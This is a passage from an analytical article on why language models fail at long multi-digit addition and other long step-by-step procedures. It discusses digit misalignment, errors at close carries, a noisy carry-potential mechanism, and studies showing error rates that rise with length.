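A misaligned answer is wrong from its first digits, so the model must have lost the alignment before or as it started to write, not through a build-up of small errors. If a model misaligns a share m(n) of all n-digit problems, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − m(n), however well it adds the digits it reads. Accuracy then falls gradually because misalignment becomes more common with length.

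The size of the shift suggests that it is related to how the models tokenize numbers. Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, usually shifted a number by one place. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted it by three places, so the typical shift was one token in both cases. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and it was more accurate at lengths divisible by three, where no shorter group is left over at the end.

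The detection method probably misses some index failures. If a model starts misaligning digits halfway through an answer, it has already written the first six digits correctly, so the method wouldn't count the error as a misalignment. Some of the 37% of GPT-5's errors that fit neither kind could be failures of this sort.

### Independent errors at close carries

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the close-carry errors. They assume that a language model gets all other columns right and makes a mistake at each close carry with probability p, regardless of what happens at the others. It then solves a sum with k close carries with probability

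(1 − p)ᵏ.

This is the earlier formula for exact match, with close carries in place of output tokens. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them and a 100-digit sum about 20. With p = 0.02, accuracy is about 0.74 for 75-digit sums and 0.67 for 100-digit sums.

They tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, choosing p to match each language model's error rate on them. The formula predicts that the first mistake comes after exactly i correct close carries with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The measured positions often matched this prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several language models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, where the lowest digits are.

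The test supports the idea that mistakes are scattered through the sum. But it can't show whether p stays the same between 20 and 100 digits, because sums with 15 close carries all have similar lengths.

The pattern also does not prove that the mistakes are random. On random sums, the hypothetical model that always fails when a carry must pass through two or more columns of 9 would get about one close carry in 40 wrong. These mistakes would be scattered almost at random because the digits are random. The model's first mistakes would therefore follow nearly the same pattern as those of a model with p = 0.025, even though it fails on the same kind of column every time.

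Having a model solve the same sum several times would help to distinguish random mistakes from a missing rule. Random mistakes should occur in different places each time, so taking the majority digit at each place over three independent attempts would reduce the error rate per close carry from 0.02 to about 0.0012 and raise accuracy at 20 close carries from 0.67 to 0.98. If the model lacks a rule for certain carries, it will repeat its mistakes and taking the majority won't help.

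### Whether random slips mean that the procedure is missing

Bie and colleagues conclude that language models haven't found a reliable implementation of addition and use error-prone strategies instead. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models lack a rule that works at every length. If p were 0.02 at all lengths, a model would handle 98% of the close carries in a 1,000-digit sum correctly. It would get the whole answer right only about 2% of the time, because it would apply the rule unreliably.

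The concentration of errors at totals of 9 and 10 is better evidence that the models don't use ordinary long addition. In long addition, a column that adds up to 10 produces a carry in the same way as one that adds up to 15, so there is no obvious reason why occasional slips in applying the rule would occur mainly at the threshold. That pattern would be expected if a model estimated how close a column came to producing a carry.

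*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes such a mechanism. It assigns each place a carry potential, which is the sum of the next column's digits divided by 10, plus the following column's divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part of this value is the carry. In 381 + 619, the columns add up to 9, 9 and 10, so the carry potential for the thousands place is

9/10 + 9/100 + 10/1000 = 1.000,

and the carry is 1. In 381 + 618, the value is 0.999 and the carry is 0. If a model computes this value with a little noise, it can end up on the wrong side of a whole number and write a digit that is off by one. The measured off-by-one errors did peak near whole numbers.

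This account fits the errors found by Bie and colleagues. A column total of 9 corresponds to carry potentials between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 to values between 1 and 1.1, so close carries are nearest the threshold. A model that works this way could add random numbers of any length with a constant error rate per column. But each additional 9 in a carry chain brings the value ten times closer to the threshold, so the model would end up guessing on long chains.

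Examining individual columns could distinguish noise from limited lookahead. In about 47% of close carries, the column's digits add up to 8 and it receives a carry, or they add up to 10 and it doesn't. The digits alone determine whether these columns produce a carry, so a model whose only fault was looking too few columns ahead would make no mistakes there, whereas a noisy estimate would cause some.

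The mechanism doesn't seem to extend to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) fitted the noise model to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on products of two-digit numbers, and it fitted worse than a constant error rate. Across all their problems, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Errors this regular are hard to describe as random slips, though the pattern was weaker in other Qwen models and absent in models from Meta and Google.

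### Error rates that grow with length

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (November 2025) tests whether the error rate per step rises with length by having models repeat one operation n times. In one task, the models replaced every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In others, they added two n-digit numbers or multiplied strings of operators from quantum mechanics place by place. The models couldn't run code or search the web.

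With a constant error rate β per step, accuracy would be e^(−βn). The study instead uses

A(n) = exp(−β₀ n αⁿ⁻¹),

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional step. If α is 1, the rate is constant. The table compares the example with p = 0.02 at each close carry with a growing rate, using β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02.

| Digits | Close carries | Accuracy, constant p = 0.02 | Accuracy, growing error rate |
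|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Up to 80 digits, the two curves differ by at most 0.07, which is hard to detect with 100 problems per length. By 150 digits, one model still solves more than half the problems and the other solves almost none. A test that stops at 100 digits can therefore miss most of the difference.

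The researchers fitted both formulas to 19 combinations of model and task, and the constant-rate formula fitted clearly worse in every case. Three other formulas for a faster decline fitted about as well as theirs, so the data don't show that the rate grows exponentially. The length at which accuracy reaches 50% hardly depended on the choice of formula. The table gives this length for two of the models.

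| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing letters, alphabet of 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Replacing letters, alphabet of 13 | 10 | 21 |
| Multiplying operator strings | 32 | 89 |
| Adding two numbers | 79 | 344 |

A limit on positions can't explain these results, because the same model failed on strings of a dozen letters and succeeded on numbers with hundreds of digits. All these lengths are also far shorter than the context window.

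The study calls the drop an accuracy cliff, but accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a stretch that varied from 0.61 to 1.55 times the length at which it reached 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, that stretch is at least 200 digits, which is gradual decay by the definition used here. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with an alphabet of four letters, it is between 4 and 11 letters, which would look like a cliff on most plots. Accuracy can therefore collapse within a few steps with no position boundary nearby.

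The researchers infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they don't specify how. Mistakes that cause further mistakes can't explain the faster decline, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The error rate must therefore rise even in answers that are correct so far. Either later steps are harder than earlier ones, or every step is harder in a longer problem. If every step is harder, mistakes within a sum could still be independent, so the result is compatible with the test on sums with 15 close carries.

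Splitting the problem into parts also tests whether the error rate is constant or grows. If it is constant, solving two halves separately gives no advantage, since e^(−βn/2) squared is e^(−βn), but if it grows, splitting helps because shorter parts are more reliable. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied operator strings in two parts, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136, and to 155 with three parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, partly because it often made mistakes when recombining the parts.

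### Longer procedures in LongProc

In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in procedures that require much longer answers. They tested 23 models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks with detailed instructions and outputs of about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Accuracy mostly fell faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on following a route between cities and on tracking where a character in a story believes an object is.

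The table shows accuracy on these tasks. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The constant-rate column extrapolates the 2,000-token score to the average length of the longest answers, 5,800 tokens for routes and 7,900 for beliefs.

| Task | Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens, constant rate | 8,000 tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
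| Routes | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Beliefs | GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Beliefs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On the belief problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy closely matched what a constant error rate would predict, while GPT-4o solved none of the 100 longest problems when 36 were expected. Chance could explain much of the small differences on the route problems. With only three lengths, we can't tell how abruptly GPT-4o's accuracy fell between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens.

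Ye and colleagues also tested whether the models' own mistakes caused the higher error rate. They divided the correct answer into four equal parts, gave the model all the parts before a certain point, and scored only the next part. Accuracy was still lower on later parts, so later steps were harder even without earlier mistakes, perhaps because the model had to find information in a longer text.

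Untrained positions are again an unlikely explanation, because the belief problems and their answers took up about 12,000 tokens and GPT-4o scored 95.6% on the RULER retrieval tasks at 64,000 tokens. Ye and colleagues also examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors in a third task, copying information from web pages into tables. Skipped rows caused 8 of them and invented details caused 7. Both kinds of error lower the same score, but only skipping a row is an index failure. Inventing a street name that isn't on the page is a different fault.
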